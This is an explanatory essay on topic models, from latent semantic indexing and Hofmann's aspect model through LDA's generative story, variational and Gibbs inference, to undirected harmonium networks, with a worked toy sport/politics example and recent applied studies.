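# Topic models and the reading of hidden units as latent themes

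## Hidden variables, word counts and two kinds of model

A topic model is a statistical model that explains which words occur in which documents of a collection, using a fairly small number of hidden variables. People can usually read one of these variables as a theme, such as sport or politics, by looking at the words that go with it. Researchers use topic models to search, sort and explore archives that are too large for anyone to read. The computer scientist David Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, fitted a model with 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* that nobody had labelled by subject. The list of most frequent words for one topic began with "human", "genome", "dna" and "genetic", and the list for another began with "evolution", "evolutionary", "species" and "organisms".

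Researchers have never fully agreed on what a hidden variable is. Some treat it as the source of the words, others as a quantity that a program computes from the words, and some avoid taking a position.

### Bags of words

Most topic models ignore word order and represent a document as a bag of words, a record of how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in it. This discards some meaning, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same bag of words, but the counts are often enough to tell what a document is about.

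In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, the paper that introduced the best-known topic model (LDA), Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) explained that the bag-of-words assumption makes words exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them has the same probability. This is weaker than assuming that words are independent. A document that contains "goal" is more likely than others to contain "match", and a bag-of-words model can represent that. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden quantity were drawn at random and every item were then drawn independently, given that quantity. A model that ignores word order is therefore already close to one with a hidden variable.

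This toy collection has two topics and a four-word vocabulary to keep the arithmetic small. In LDA and most later work, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so each row below adds up to 1.

| Topic | goal | match | vote | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Politics | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The document is "goal match vote", perhaps all that remains of a report on a football club whose members have a decision to make.

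The model contains only the two rows of numbers, not the names "sport" and "politics". *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls such variables anonymous, meaning that no human concept defines them in advance. Blei points out that even the name "topic model" came afterwards. The distributions turned out to look like topics for almost any collection that people tried.

### Hidden variables and the posterior

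A hidden variable, or latent variable, is a model quantity that is not observed and has to be inferred from the data. In the toy collection, the words are observed and the topic is hidden.

Suppose first that every document has exactly one topic, and that sport and politics are equally likely before the words are known. The sport topic gives the document's three words a probability of 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.0101. The politics topic gives them 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.0011. The words are nine times as likely under sport as under politics, so, given the words, the probability of sport is 0.9 and that of politics is 0.1. These two probabilities make up the posterior, which is the probability distribution of the hidden variables once the words are known.

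With two topics and one choice per document, this takes one line of arithmetic. In LDA, each word has its own topic, and the topics themselves are also unknown. An exact answer would require a sum over every way of assigning the collection's words to topics, and a collection can contain millions of words. Blei calls that sum intractable, so practical algorithms approximate the posterior instead.

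### From factors to aspects

The early work behind topic models came out of a problem in search, which is that people use different words for the same thing. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, cited a finding that two people choose the same main key word for a well-known object less than 20% of the time. A search engine that matches words will therefore miss relevant documents, and because most words have several meanings, it will also return irrelevant ones.

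Their remedy, latent semantic indexing, starts from a large table with a row for each word and a column for each document. A standard technique from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, approximates the table with a much smaller set of numbers, usually 50 to 100 "factors" for each word and document. Documents with similar patterns of word use end up close together even if they share no words. In a small demonstration with nine titles of technical memoranda, five were about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory. The query "human computer interaction" shared words with only three of the five, but the method placed all five near the query and none of the other four. (Deerwester and colleagues chose the titles so that two factors would be enough, so this is an illustration more than a test.)

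Deerwester and colleagues suggested thinking of the factors roughly as "artificial concepts", but made no attempt to interpret them. By "semantic structure" they meant only the correlations in how words appear across documents.

The word "aspect" arrived with the probabilistic versions. In *Learning from Dyadic Data*, Hofmann, Puzicha and Jordan (1998) studied observations that come in pairs, such as a document and a word in it. They called a class of documents a cluster and a class of pairs an aspect, so two words in the same document can belong to different aspects. An aspect need not be a theme. When they fitted the model to pairs of neighbouring words in the Bible, one aspect joined "two", "seven" and "three" to words that tend to follow them, such as "years", "thousand" and "cubits", which is a pattern of grammar and counting rather than a subject.

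A year later Hofmann (1999), in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis*, applied the aspect model to documents as a replacement for latent semantic indexing. Its central formula is

P(w | d) = Σ P(w | z) P(z | d), summed over the classes z.

The probability of word w in document d is the average of the word's probabilities under each class, weighted by that class's share of the document.

Under the one-topic assumption, the toy document's posterior for sport was 0.9, and it moves towards certainty as the document gets longer. Repeating the three words once raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, although the proportion of sport words is unchanged. Under the aspect model, with the two topics held fixed, the mixture that makes the document most probable is about 71% sport and 29% politics, and repeating the words does not change it. With that mixture, "goal" belongs to sport with probability 0.96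 and "vote" to politics with probability 0.79. The document is now partly about each topic, as most readers would say.

Hofmann's own example was the word "segment". He fitted 128 classes to 1,568 abstracts of papers on clustering and found two classes that gave the word a high probability, one about images and one about speech. The model assigned the word to the image class with probability 0.95 in an abstract on medical imaging, and to the speech class with probability 0.87 in an abstract on identifying speakers. He also thought his classes were easier to interpret than the factors of latent semantic indexing, an earlier method. Each class is a readable probability distribution over words, whereas those factors are directions in a space that have no obvious meaning and can involve negative numbers.

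Blei and colleagues then described Hofmann's classes as representations of "topics", which has been the more common word since. They objected that the aspect model learns mixtures only for the documents in its training set and has no natural way to assign a probability to a new one. LDA fixes this by making the mixture a hidden random variable.

### Generative and discriminative models

Hofmann recommended his model partly because it was a proper generative model of the data. A generative model assigns a probability to the data themselves, here the words, while a discriminative model only predicts some output from the data. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, make this distinction for classifiers, which sort inputs x into classes y. A generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y) and then uses Bayes' rule to find the class, while a discriminative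 one learns p(y | x), or a direct map from inputs to classes.

If we again assume one topic per document, a discriminative program could score the toy document by adding 2.2 for every "goal" or "match", subtracting 2.2 for every "vote" or "tax", and converting the total into a probability with the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The total for "goal match vote" is 2.2, which gives a probability of sport of 0.9, the same as the posterior above. The two probabilities match because 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9, the ratio of 0.45 to 0.05.

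Unlike the two topics, the scoring rule does not include how often "goal" occurs in sports reports, and it cannot produce a new document. The generative model can produce one, and it also gives the probability of the three words, which is about 0.0056 averaged over the two topics.

The choice also affects learning. Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes, a generative classifier, with logistic regression, a discriminative one that draws the same kind of boundary between classes. With unlimited data, logistic regression has lower or equal error. But naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with far fewer examples. Under some conditions, the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of input features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features. Both classifiers learned from examples with known classes, but a topic model has no such labels,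 so anyone who treats topics as predictions has to explain what is being predicted.

### Directed and undirected models

One can draw a topic model as a network with two layers, one of words and one of hidden variables, which are called hidden units in this setting. The lines between the layers may or may not have arrowheads.

In a directed model, the arrows run from the hidden units to the words. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the standard method of choosing a distribution p(z) for the hidden variable and a distribution p(x | z) for the observation given the hidden variable, then summing or integrating over z to get p(x). LDA and the aspect model both have this form. The arrows make it natural to read the model causally, with the topic coming first and the words following from it.

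The lines in an undirected model have no arrows, so neither the hidden unit nor the word comes first. Each line has a weight that measures how well a state of the hidden unit and a state of the word go together. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) describes the relationship as one of "affinity, rather than causality". The main example is the harmonium, a two-layer network with no lines within either layer. A harmonium with binary units is a restricted Boltzmann machine.

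The missing arrowheads affect computation. In a directed model, independent hidden causes become dependent once their common effect is known. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. You are on holiday and hear that your alarm at home has gone off, so you fear a burglary. Then the radio reports a small earthquake near your home, and you relax, because earthquakes sometimes set off the alarm. Although burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, news of the earthquake has made a burglary seem less likely. This is called explaining away. It tends to give explanations with few causes, but it also prevents us from working out the hidden variables one at a time.

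Once the words are known, each hidden unit in a harmonium depends on them alone, so a single pass computes all the hidden units. Welling, Rosen-Zvi and Hinton (2004), in *Exponential Family Harmoniums with an Application to Information Retrieval*, presented this as the advantage for search, where a system has to place a new query among the topics quickly. The drawback is a normalising constant that covers every possible state of the network, which makes training harder and the exact probability of a document infeasible to compute. They did not claim that either kind of model was better overall.

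### One network, two readings

Xing, Yan and Hauptmann (2005), in *Mining Associated Text and Images with Dual-Wing Harmoniums*, built a harmonium for news video, with caption words and picture colours as its inputs. They noted that two sets of probabilities define the network completely, those of the inputs given the hidden units and those of the hidden units given the inputs. From this they concluded that one may think of the hidden units as "latent topic aspects" that "define how the inputs are generated", even though the network's symmetry might seem to rule out any talk of causes. They added that it is also valid to view the units as predictors that a discriminative model computes from the inputs.

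The network has one weight for each pair of hidden unit and word. If the weight between a sport unit and "goal" is large, a high value of the unit raises the expected count of "goal", and an occurrence of "goal" raises the expected value of the unit. The unit can therefore be read as producing the words or as responding to them. Both readings describe the same model, so a good fit to the data is not evidence for one over the other.

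Yet the readings seem to make different claims. For example, the statement that "goal match vote" is mostly about sport can be read generatively, as a claim about where the words came from, which could be false even if the arithmetic was correct. If it is read as a prediction, it reports the result of a calculation on three word counts. Once the arithmetic is correct, little else in it could be wrong unless one adds what the result was supposed to predict.

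Bengio and colleagues ask whether hidden units in neural networks in general are "latent random variables" or "computational nodes". They thought the question had received little attention because researchers were mostly training one layer at a time, where the two views nearly agree. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the calculation that produces the features is exactly the one that infers the hidden variables, but in deeper networks the two calculations differ.

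Hidden units can be viewed in four ways. In the generative view, they produce the words. In the undirected view, units and words influence each other, and in the discriminative view, the units are predictors computed from the words. The summary view treats them only as useful descriptions. The disagreement between these views comes down to four questions. Do the data determine the hidden units, or would other units fit as well? Do people agree on what a unit means? Do language models contain such units even though their designers never put topics into them, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) suggests? And does changing a unit change the text as one would expect from its label?

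## The generative view: topics produce the words

In the generative view, a topic is a source of words. The toy document "goal match vote" contains "goal" and "match" because it is partly about sport, and "vote" because it is partly about politics. A topic model works backwards from the words to the topics that probably produced them.

This view is plausible partly because people write in order to say something. In *Finding scientific topics*, Griffiths and Steyvers (2004) argued that generative models suit text particularly well because words are "explicitly intended to communicate a latent structure", namely their meaning. A newspaper article has an author who meant something by it, unlike a table of rainfall. If topics produce words, a model with topics should predict new documents well, and an algorithm should be able to recover the topics from documents deliberately generated from them.

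### How LDA produces a document

LDA is a procedure for writing documents at random. Blei and Lafferty (2009), in *Topic Models*, call it an "imaginary random process", and nobody supposes that journalists work this way. The procedure starts from a fixed set of k topics and repeats these steps for every document:

1. Choose the number of words, N.
2. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ (theta), from a Dirichlet distribution.
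3. For each of the N words, draw a topic z according to the proportions, then draw a word w from that topic.

The Dirichlet distribution produces lists of positive shares that add up to 1, which is what topic proportions are. It has one positive parameter, α (alpha), for each topic, and its density is

p(θ | α) ∝ θ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × θₖ^(αₖ − 1)

If the two topics are sport and politics and both Dirichlet parameters (α) equal 1, every split between them is equally likely. Larger values favour even splits, and values below 1 favour documents in which a few topics dominate. In the book chapter *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths (2006) suggest interpreting α as an imagined count of words seen from each topic before reading the document.

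Suppose the draw gives 70% sport and 30% politics. The next word is then "goal" with probability 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.33, and "vote" with probability 0.17. One run might draw the three topics sport, sport and politics, and then the words "goal", "match" and "vote".

Multiplying the steps together gives the joint probability of everything in the document, hidden and observed:

p(θ, z, w | α, β) = p(θ | α) × Π p(zₙ | θ) p(wₙ | zₙ, β), with the product taken over the N words.

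Here β (beta) is the table of word probabilities, which in the toy collection has one row for sport and one for politics. For the run just described, the product is 1 × (0.7 × 0.45) × (0.7 × 0.45) × (0.3 × 0.45), or about 0.013.

The model has three levels, with parameters α and β shared by the whole collection, a θ for each document, and a z for each word. A simpler clustering model draws a single topic for the whole document, which is the assumption under which the toy document had a posterior of 0.9 for sport. Blei and colleagues pointed out that letting documents mix topics requires only one extra parameter.

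In a fuller version, the procedure also draws the topics from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter η (eta), so every word has some probability in every topic. Without this smoothing, a new document would have zero probability if it contained a word that was not in the training collection.

### Exchangeable words and the hidden mixture

The generative view also has a mathematical argument in its favour, which is de Finetti's theorem. For an infinite exchangeable sequence of words, it guarantees a hidden quantity θ such that

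p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∫ p(θ) Π p(wₙ | θ) dθ

The integral averages over every value that θ could take.

In the toy collection, with both values of α equal to 1, the first word of a document is "match" with probability 0.25. If the first word is "goal", the probability that the second is "match" rises to about 0.30, because "goal" is evidence that the document leans towards sport. The two words are dependent only through the hidden topic proportions θ, so someone who already knew θ would learn nothing about the second word from the first.

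Blei and colleagues applied the theorem to the topics of the words. They assumed that each topic produces words with fixed probabilities and that the topics within a document are exchangeable. The theorem then gives

p(w, z) = ∫ p(θ) Π p(zₙ | θ) p(wₙ | zₙ) dθ

and choosing a Dirichlet distribution for p(θ) turns this into LDA.

The argument supports a hidden mixture better than it supports themes. Applied directly to the words, the theorem implies only that each document has a hidden word distribution. That this distribution is a blend of a few topics is an extra assumption, and it can be false. With the two toy topics, for example, the probability of "goal" must lie between 0.05 and 0.45 whatever the proportions, so the model fits poorly when nine out of ten words in a document are "goal".

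The starting assumption, exchangeability, is also a poor description of language. Blei and colleagues called it a major simplification and justified it mainly by computational efficiency. De Finetti's theorem also doesn't hold for every finite sequence. Cards dealt from a pack are exchangeable, but a card that has been dealt can't appear again, and no mixture of independent draws from the same distribution can reproduce that.

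### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

To find the themes in a document, one has to run the procedure backwards using Bayes' rule, which is easier to read without α and β:

p(θ, z | w) = p(θ, z, w) / p(w)

The numerator is the joint probability, which is easy to compute. The denominator is the total probability of the words over all possible topic proportions and all possible assignments of topics to words.

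The toy document has three words and two topics, so there are only eight ways to assign topics to words. Summing their probabilities gives the document a probability of about 0.0123, more than twice the 0.0056 under the one-topic assumption, because a document can now mix topics. The most likely assignment, with a posterior probability of 0.62, gives "goal" and "match" to sport and "vote" to politics. Averaged over all eight assignments, the expected share of sport is 60%.

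Griffiths and Steyvers fitted 300 topics to 28,154 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which contain about three million word occurrences. The number of ways to assign a topic to each occurrence has about 7.5 million digits.

The sum would be manageable if it split into a separate small sum for each word, but the observed words make the hidden variables depend on each other. If "vote" came from the sport topic, the document is probably more about sport than it seemed, and that changes the topic probabilities for "goal" and "match". This is the same explaining away that links burglaries and earthquakes once the alarm has gone off.

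### Variational inference on the toy document

Blei and colleagues approximated the true posterior with a simpler distribution, q, in which the topic proportions and the topics of the individual words are all independent. They looked for the q closest to the true posterior as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

The divergence involves the true posterior, so nobody can compute it directly. But the logarithm of the document's probability equals the divergence plus a computable quantity, L. Since the document's probability does not depend on q, changing q to raise L lowers the divergence by the same amount. Variational inference therefore replaces a sum that is infeasible to compute with an optimisation problem.

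The distribution q has two sets of parameters. For each word, φ (phi) gives the probability of each topic, and for the document as a whole, γ (gamma) holds the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the proportions. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two updates, which the algorithm repeats until the numbers settle:

φₙᵢ ∝ βᵢ,wₙ × exp(Ψ(γᵢ))

γᵢ = αᵢ + Σ φₙᵢ, summed over the words n.

Ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The update for φ resembles Bayes' rule, since it multiplies the probability of the word under topic i by a measure of how common topic i is in the document. The update for γ adds the expected number of words from topic i to the starting value α.

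With both values of α equal to 1, the algorithm starts by splitting the toy document's three words equally between the topics, so both values of γ are 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. Because they are equal, the digamma terms cancel and only the word probabilities matter.

| | Sport | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| γ at the start | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| φ for "goal" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| φ for "match" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| φ for "vote" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
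| γ after one step | 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 | 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 |

In the next step, the document's overall topic mix begins to affect the topic probabilities for each word. Sport now has the larger γ, which multiplies its odds for every word by about 1.49. The probability that "vote" came from sport rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and γ moves to about (3.0, 2.0). The values settle near (3.04, 1.96), a mix of 61% sport and 39% politics.

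That is very close to the exact figure of 60%. Both are lower than the 71% from Hofmann's aspect model, because LDA averages over all plausible mixtures and α acts like one extra word from each topic. The approximation is less accurate for single words. It gives "vote" a 0.16 probability of coming from sport, where the exact answer is 0.22, and it gives "goal" 0.94 instead of 0.90. These probabilities are too close to 0 and 1 because the algorithm treats the hidden variables as independent.

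So far the topics were fixed. To learn them, the algorithm runs the updates for every document, then recomputes each topic by adding up the shares φ that each vocabulary word received across the collection. It repeats both steps until L stops improving. The result depends on the starting point, so Blei and colleagues seeded each topic with five documents to avoid poor solutions in which several topics are the same.

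### Collapsed Gibbs sampling

Griffiths and Steyvers took a different route. The Dirichlet distribution has convenient algebra that allows one to integrate out the proportions and the topics exactly, so that only the topic of each word remains unknown. This is why statisticians call the method "collapsed". The algorithm gives every word a starting topic, then visits the words one at a time and draws a new topic k for each, with probability proportional to

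[(n(k, w) + η) / (n(k) + Vη)] × (n(d, k) + α)

Here n(k, w) is the number of times word w currently has topic k, n(k) is the total number of words with topic k, n(d, k) is the number of words with topic k in the word's document d, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The counts exclude the word being updated. The fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic, and the last factor measures how common the topic is in the document.

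In the toy collection the two topics are fixed, so the fraction is the number in the table. Suppose "goal" and "match" currently have the topic sport and the algorithm is reassigning "vote". Sport scores 0.05 × (2 + 1) = 0.15 and politics scores 0.45 × (0 + 1) = 0.45, so the algorithm chooses politics three times out of four. After many passes, the frequency of each assignment is close to its exact posterior probability. The early passes still reflect the arbitrary starting assignments, so users discard them.

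The rule also helps explain why topics tend to look like themes. Griffiths and Steyvers noted that the model favours assignments that balance few topics per document against few words per topic. Many different words in a document must share a topic if the document has few topics, and those words must recur if each topic has few words. Words that regularly occur together meet both conditions, and such words are often about the same thing.

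### Recovering topics that someone planted

One can test the backwards step by generating documents from known topics and checking whether the algorithm recovers them. Steyvers and Griffiths made 16 short documents from two topics, one giving equal probability to "money", "loan" and "bank", and the other to "river", "stream" and "bank". After 64 passes, Gibbs sampling estimated the probabilities as 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39 for the money topic, and 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 for the river topic. These are reasonably close to a third each, given so little data. The algorithm also sorted the occurrences of "bank" into those about money and those about rivers.

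Griffiths and Steyvers ran a larger test with pictures in place of documents. They used 2,000 images of 25 pixels each, built from ten hidden "topics," each a horizontal or vertical bar. Most of the images looked like noise, but all three algorithms recovered the bars. Gibbs sampling was fastest, ahead of variational inference and expectation propagation.

Because the model itself generated the documents, these tests show that the inference works when the model's assumptions are true, but not whether those assumptions are true of newspapers.

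### The experiments of 2003

Blei and colleagues tested how well LDA predicts unseen documents, using 5,225 abstracts of research on the worm *C. elegans* (28,414 different terms) and 16,333 Associated Press articles (23,075 terms). They trained on 90% of each collection and tested on the other 10%.

Their measure was perplexity, which is calculated as

perplexity = exp(−Σ log p(w_d) / Σ N_d), summed over the test documents d.

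Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing evenly among 1,000 words.

The competitors were a single word distribution for the whole collection, a model with one topic per document (the "mixture of unigrams"), and the aspect model. In their basic form, the two models with topics failed badly. These are some of their perplexities on the Associated Press articles:

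| Number of topics | One topic per document | Aspect model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,266 | 7,052 |
| 10 | 1.93 × 10¹⁷ | 63,800 |
| 50 | 4.19 × 10¹⁰⁶ | 5,040,000 |
| 200 | 3.51 × 10²⁶⁴ | 13,100,000 |

Guessing evenly among all the words would give a perplexity of at most 23,075, so most of these models did much worse than guessing. Both had overfitted, meaning they had adapted so closely to the training documents that they predicted other documents poorly.

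If each document has only one topic, adding topics divides the training documents into ever smaller groups. A new document will probably contain a word that never occurred in its best-matching group. The model gives that word almost no probability, and one such word is enough to make the probability of the whole document very low.

The aspect model overfits because it learns a separate set of topic proportions for each training document. With M documents, k topics and V vocabulary words, it has kV + kM parameters, which grows with the size of the collection, while LDA has only k + kV. The aspect model also has to reuse the proportions of a training document for each new document. As the number of topics rises, any training document is less likely to have a suitable mixture.

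Both problems have remedies, which Blei and colleagues used in their comparison with LDA. They smoothed the one-topic model and let the aspect model refit its proportions to each test document, a step known as "folding in". They considered this an unfair advantage for the aspect model because it adjusts the model to the test data, but LDA still had the lowest perplexity on both collections. In *Statistical modeling of biomedical corpora*, Blei, Franks and colleagues (2006) returned to the worm literature and again found that LDA predicted better than the single distribution and the one-topic model.

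Two smaller experiments tested other uses. Using about 8,000 Reuters news stories, Blei and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 15,818 word features and again on the values of γ for 50 topics. It was usually slightly more accurate with the 50 values, although they thought the result needed more support. They also treated film viewers as documents and the films each viewer liked as words, then tested how well the models predicted a film that had been left out. LDA again performed best.

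The film result shows the limits of prediction as evidence. Good prediction suggests that documents, or viewers, mix a limited number of recurring patterns in different proportions, but it is much weaker evidence that the patterns are themes. Blei and colleagues said in a footnote that they were not claiming this, and their results did not depend on it.

### "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education"

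Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles. They printed the fifteen most probable words for four of the topics and gave each a name. The "Arts" list began with "new", "film", "show" and "music", the "Budgets" list with "million", "tax", "program" and "budget", and the "Children" list with "children", "women", "people" and "child".

The list of fifteen words for the "Education" topic began with "school", "students", "schools" and "education", but it also included "Haiti", "Manigat" and "Namphy". Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy each led Haiti's government in 1988, around the time of the articles. Blei and colleagues did not explain why Haitian politics shared a topic with schools.

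LDA allows a topic like this, because it requires only that a topic be a probability distribution over words, not that the words share one subject. The mixture is a problem for the generative view, or at least for its reading of the label. If a topic is a theme that produced the words, it is hard to say what single theme produced both "teachers" and "Namphy". The person who chose the name "Education" described most of the list and left out the rest.

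Blei and colleagues then gave the model a new article, which reported that the William Randolph Hearst Foundation would donate $1.25 million to Lincoln Center, the Metropolitan Opera, the New York Philharmonic and the Juilliard School. Subtracting α from γ gives the expected number of words from each topic, just as 2.9 − 1 gave 1.9 words from sport in the toy document. This number was close to zero for most of the 100 topics. Only four topics had an expected count of at least one word, and they were the four that Blei and colleagues had named.

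That is a sensible division for a story about money for the performing arts and a music school. But the model spread the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" over several topics. LDA chooses a topic for each word separately and ignores word order, so it cannot take into account that these four words appeared side by side. Once the topic proportions are fixed, each word of the name goes to whichever topic suits it best. Blei and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested dropping the assumption that word order is irrelevant.

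Later examples fit the generative reading better. Steyvers and Griffiths fitted 300 topics to over 37,000 passages from educational texts, and three of the topics gave "play" a high probability: one about music, one about literature and the theatre, and one about games. The algorithm assigned "play" to the music topic in a passage on the jazz musician Bix Beiderbecke, and to the games topic in a passage about a boy with a book of games. It had no dictionary and separated the senses using only the other words in each passage.

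The topics found in the PNAS abstracts could be compared with human judgement, because authors had filed their papers under 33 categories such as Ecology and Pharmacology. Griffiths and Steyvers did not give these categories to the algorithm, but afterwards used the 2,620 abstracts from 2001 to find the topic that best distinguished each category from the others. A topic about global climate change best matched Ecology, Geology and Geophysics, and one about natural selection best matched Evolution and Population Biology.

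Griffiths and Steyvers chose the best-matching topic for each category, so some agreement was bound to appear. The method did not guarantee that the top words of the chosen topics would suit the categories, but in nearly every case they did. The exception was Economic Sciences, which had only three abstracts that year and matched a topic of general scientific vocabulary. Griffiths and Steyvers added that some topics were not areas of research, but consisted of words that scientists use to describe data or to express tentative conclusions.

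### Changing the story

A practical strength of the generative view is that people can change any part of the procedure they dislike. For example, LDA treats the topics in a document as nearly independent, but an article about genetics is more likely to also be about disease than about X-ray astronomy. Blei and Lafferty's correlated topic model replaces LDA's Dirichlet distribution with one that allows topics to be correlated. It predicts new documents better than LDA, but inference is slower and more complicated.

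A dynamic topic model lets topics change over time, with each year's version of a topic starting from the previous year's. "Dynamic Topic Models" fits one to 140,000 articles published in *Science* between 1880 and 2002. In 1880 the top words of one topic were "energy", "molecules", "atoms", "molecular" and "matter", and by 1920 they were "atom", "atoms", "energy", "electrons" and "electron". It makes sense to call this one theme whose vocabulary changed as physics did, whereas a plain list of word counts contains no theme that could change.

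### Where LDA is still in use

Neural language models have not replaced LDA in the analysis of large archives. *What Do Central Bankers Talk About?* (Feldkircher, Koráb and Teliha, 2025) compares three methods on 20,150 speeches by central bankers. One is a version of LDA that starts from keywords supplied by the researcher. The other two, BERTopic and FASTopic, are newer and use numerical representations of text from a neural network. The LDA version with 15 topics gave the best balance between topic coherence and variety. The newer methods had trouble dividing a long speech among several subjects.

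*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 6,520 papers, in which LDA scored 0.36 for coherence and BERTopic 0.02. Both comparisons relied on automatic scores, and neither shows that LDA would score higher on short texts or without careful vocabulary preparation. *Research trends in peritoneal dialysis literature* (2026) uses LDA to sort medical abstracts, and *Representation of drug addiction in Pakistani print media* (2026) uses it to sort newspaper coverage.

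In *The limits of Antarctic conservation governance*, Carter, Botelho and colleagues (2026) chose LDA because it treats a document as a mixture of topics, which let them measure how much of each text concerned a given threat. They fitted 90 topics to 85,096 scientific abstracts and 5,924 policy papers from Antarctic Treaty meetings. Threats from outside the region, such as climate change, took up 20.1% of the abstracts but only 6.9% of the policy papers.

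Carter and colleagues each looked at the 25 top words of every topic, then read in full the ten most typical documents for any topic that seemed relevant. They kept a topic only if all ten documents concerned the threat and the whole team agreed. They warned that some topics did not correspond neatly to one threat, and that the model could measure how much a subject came up but not what people said about it.

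The generative story comes closest to a literal description in a study that uses no text. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) examines the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Member organisations take the place of documents, and the working groups to which they send representatives take the place of words. The model assigns each representative a topic of interest and then a group that suits it. A company may well decide that it cares about online payments, for example, and then pick a group to join, whereas nobody writes an article by drawing words at random.

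## The undirected view: hidden units and words shape each other

In the undirected view, a hidden unit is a feature with a symmetric weight to every word in the vocabulary, so neither the unit nor the word is generated first.

The network behind this view comes from cognitive science. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, asked how a person who gets a headache in a restaurant thinks of asking the waitress for an aspirin. This request is not part of the usual plan for a headache, which is to go to the medicine cabinet at home, or the usual plan for a restaurant, which is to have a meal. Smolensky proposed that memory contains small "knowledge atoms" instead of finished plans, and that these atoms combine afresh in each situation. He built a network on this idea, called the harmonium, in which the hidden units are the atoms. A theme such as sport may therefore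 need several units, each of which may also contribute to other themes.

### One binary unit and the toy document

This example uses the same four-word vocabulary and a single hidden unit h, which is either off (0) or on (1). Its weights are +1 for "goal" and "match" and −1 for "vote" and "tax". Words and units can also have biases, which make them more or less likely regardless of the rest of the network, but here all biases are zero.

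The probability that the unit is on is σ(s), where s is the sum of the weights of the words in the document and σ is the logistic function. For "goal match vote" the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the probability is σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

In the other direction, the unit sets the probability of each word:

p(w | h) = exp(h × W_w) / Σ exp(h × W_v), summed over all words v in the vocabulary.

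This formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

| Unit | goal | match | vote | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| On | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The "on" row is nearly the sport topic of the LDA example, and weights of about 1.1 would reproduce it exactly. When this unit is off, it has no effect on the words, so the "off" row isn't the politics topic. The model would need a separate unit for politics.

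### The exponential family harmonium

Welling and colleagues extended the harmonium from binary units to many other kinds of variable. They began with a separate distribution for each observed variable xᵢ and each hidden variable hⱼ, all from the exponential family. This is a broad class that includes the normal distribution, the Poisson distribution for counts and the choice between on and off. In each case the logarithm of the probability is, up to a constant, a sum of parameters multiplied by "features", which are functions of the variable. They then added one term for every pair of an observed and a hidden variable. With one feature per variable, the joint distribution is

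p(x, h) ∝ exp[ Σ θᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ λⱼ gⱼ(hⱼ) + Σ Wᵢⱼ fᵢ(xᵢ) gⱼ(hⱼ) ]

Here f and g are the features, θ and λ are the biases, and W holds the weights. In the toy network, f counts the occurrences of a word, g is simply h, and the first two sums are zero.

Both conditional distributions follow from this one formula. If we fix the hidden variables, the last sum merges with the first, and each observed variable keeps its original kind of distribution with a shifted parameter:

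θᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼ gⱼ(hⱼ), summed over the hidden units j.

If we fix the words instead, each hidden variable has the shifted parameter

λⱼ + Σ Wᵢⱼ fᵢ(xᵢ), summed over the words i.

The same weight matrix W is used to infer the hidden units from the words and to predict the words from the hidden units. No term connects one hidden unit to another, so they are independent given the words, and one matrix multiplication is enough to infer them all.

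In a harmonium, the hidden variables depend on each other before the words are known. The designer of an LDA model chooses a Dirichlet prior for the topic proportions, whereas a harmonium's prior over its hidden variables follows from the weights, often in ways that are hard to predict.

### Multiplying instead of mixing

LDA averages its topics, whereas a harmonium multiplies the effects of its hidden units. *The Rate Adapting Poisson Model for Information Retrieval and Object Recognition* (Gehler, Holub and Welling, 2006) describes LDA as combining topics in the probability domain and the harmonium as combining them in the log-probability domain, since adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities.

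A second binary unit in the toy network illustrates the difference. It has weights of +1 for "goal" and "vote" and −1 for "match" and "tax", and a reader might label it "things people count".

| | goal | match | vote | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sport unit on | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Only the counting unit on | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Even mixture of the two rows | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
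| Both units on in a harmonium | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Both units favour "goal", so together they make it much more probable than either does alone. No mixture of the first two rows can raise "goal" above 0.44. The same limit kept the probability of "goal" between 0.05 and 0.45 in the toy version of LDA.

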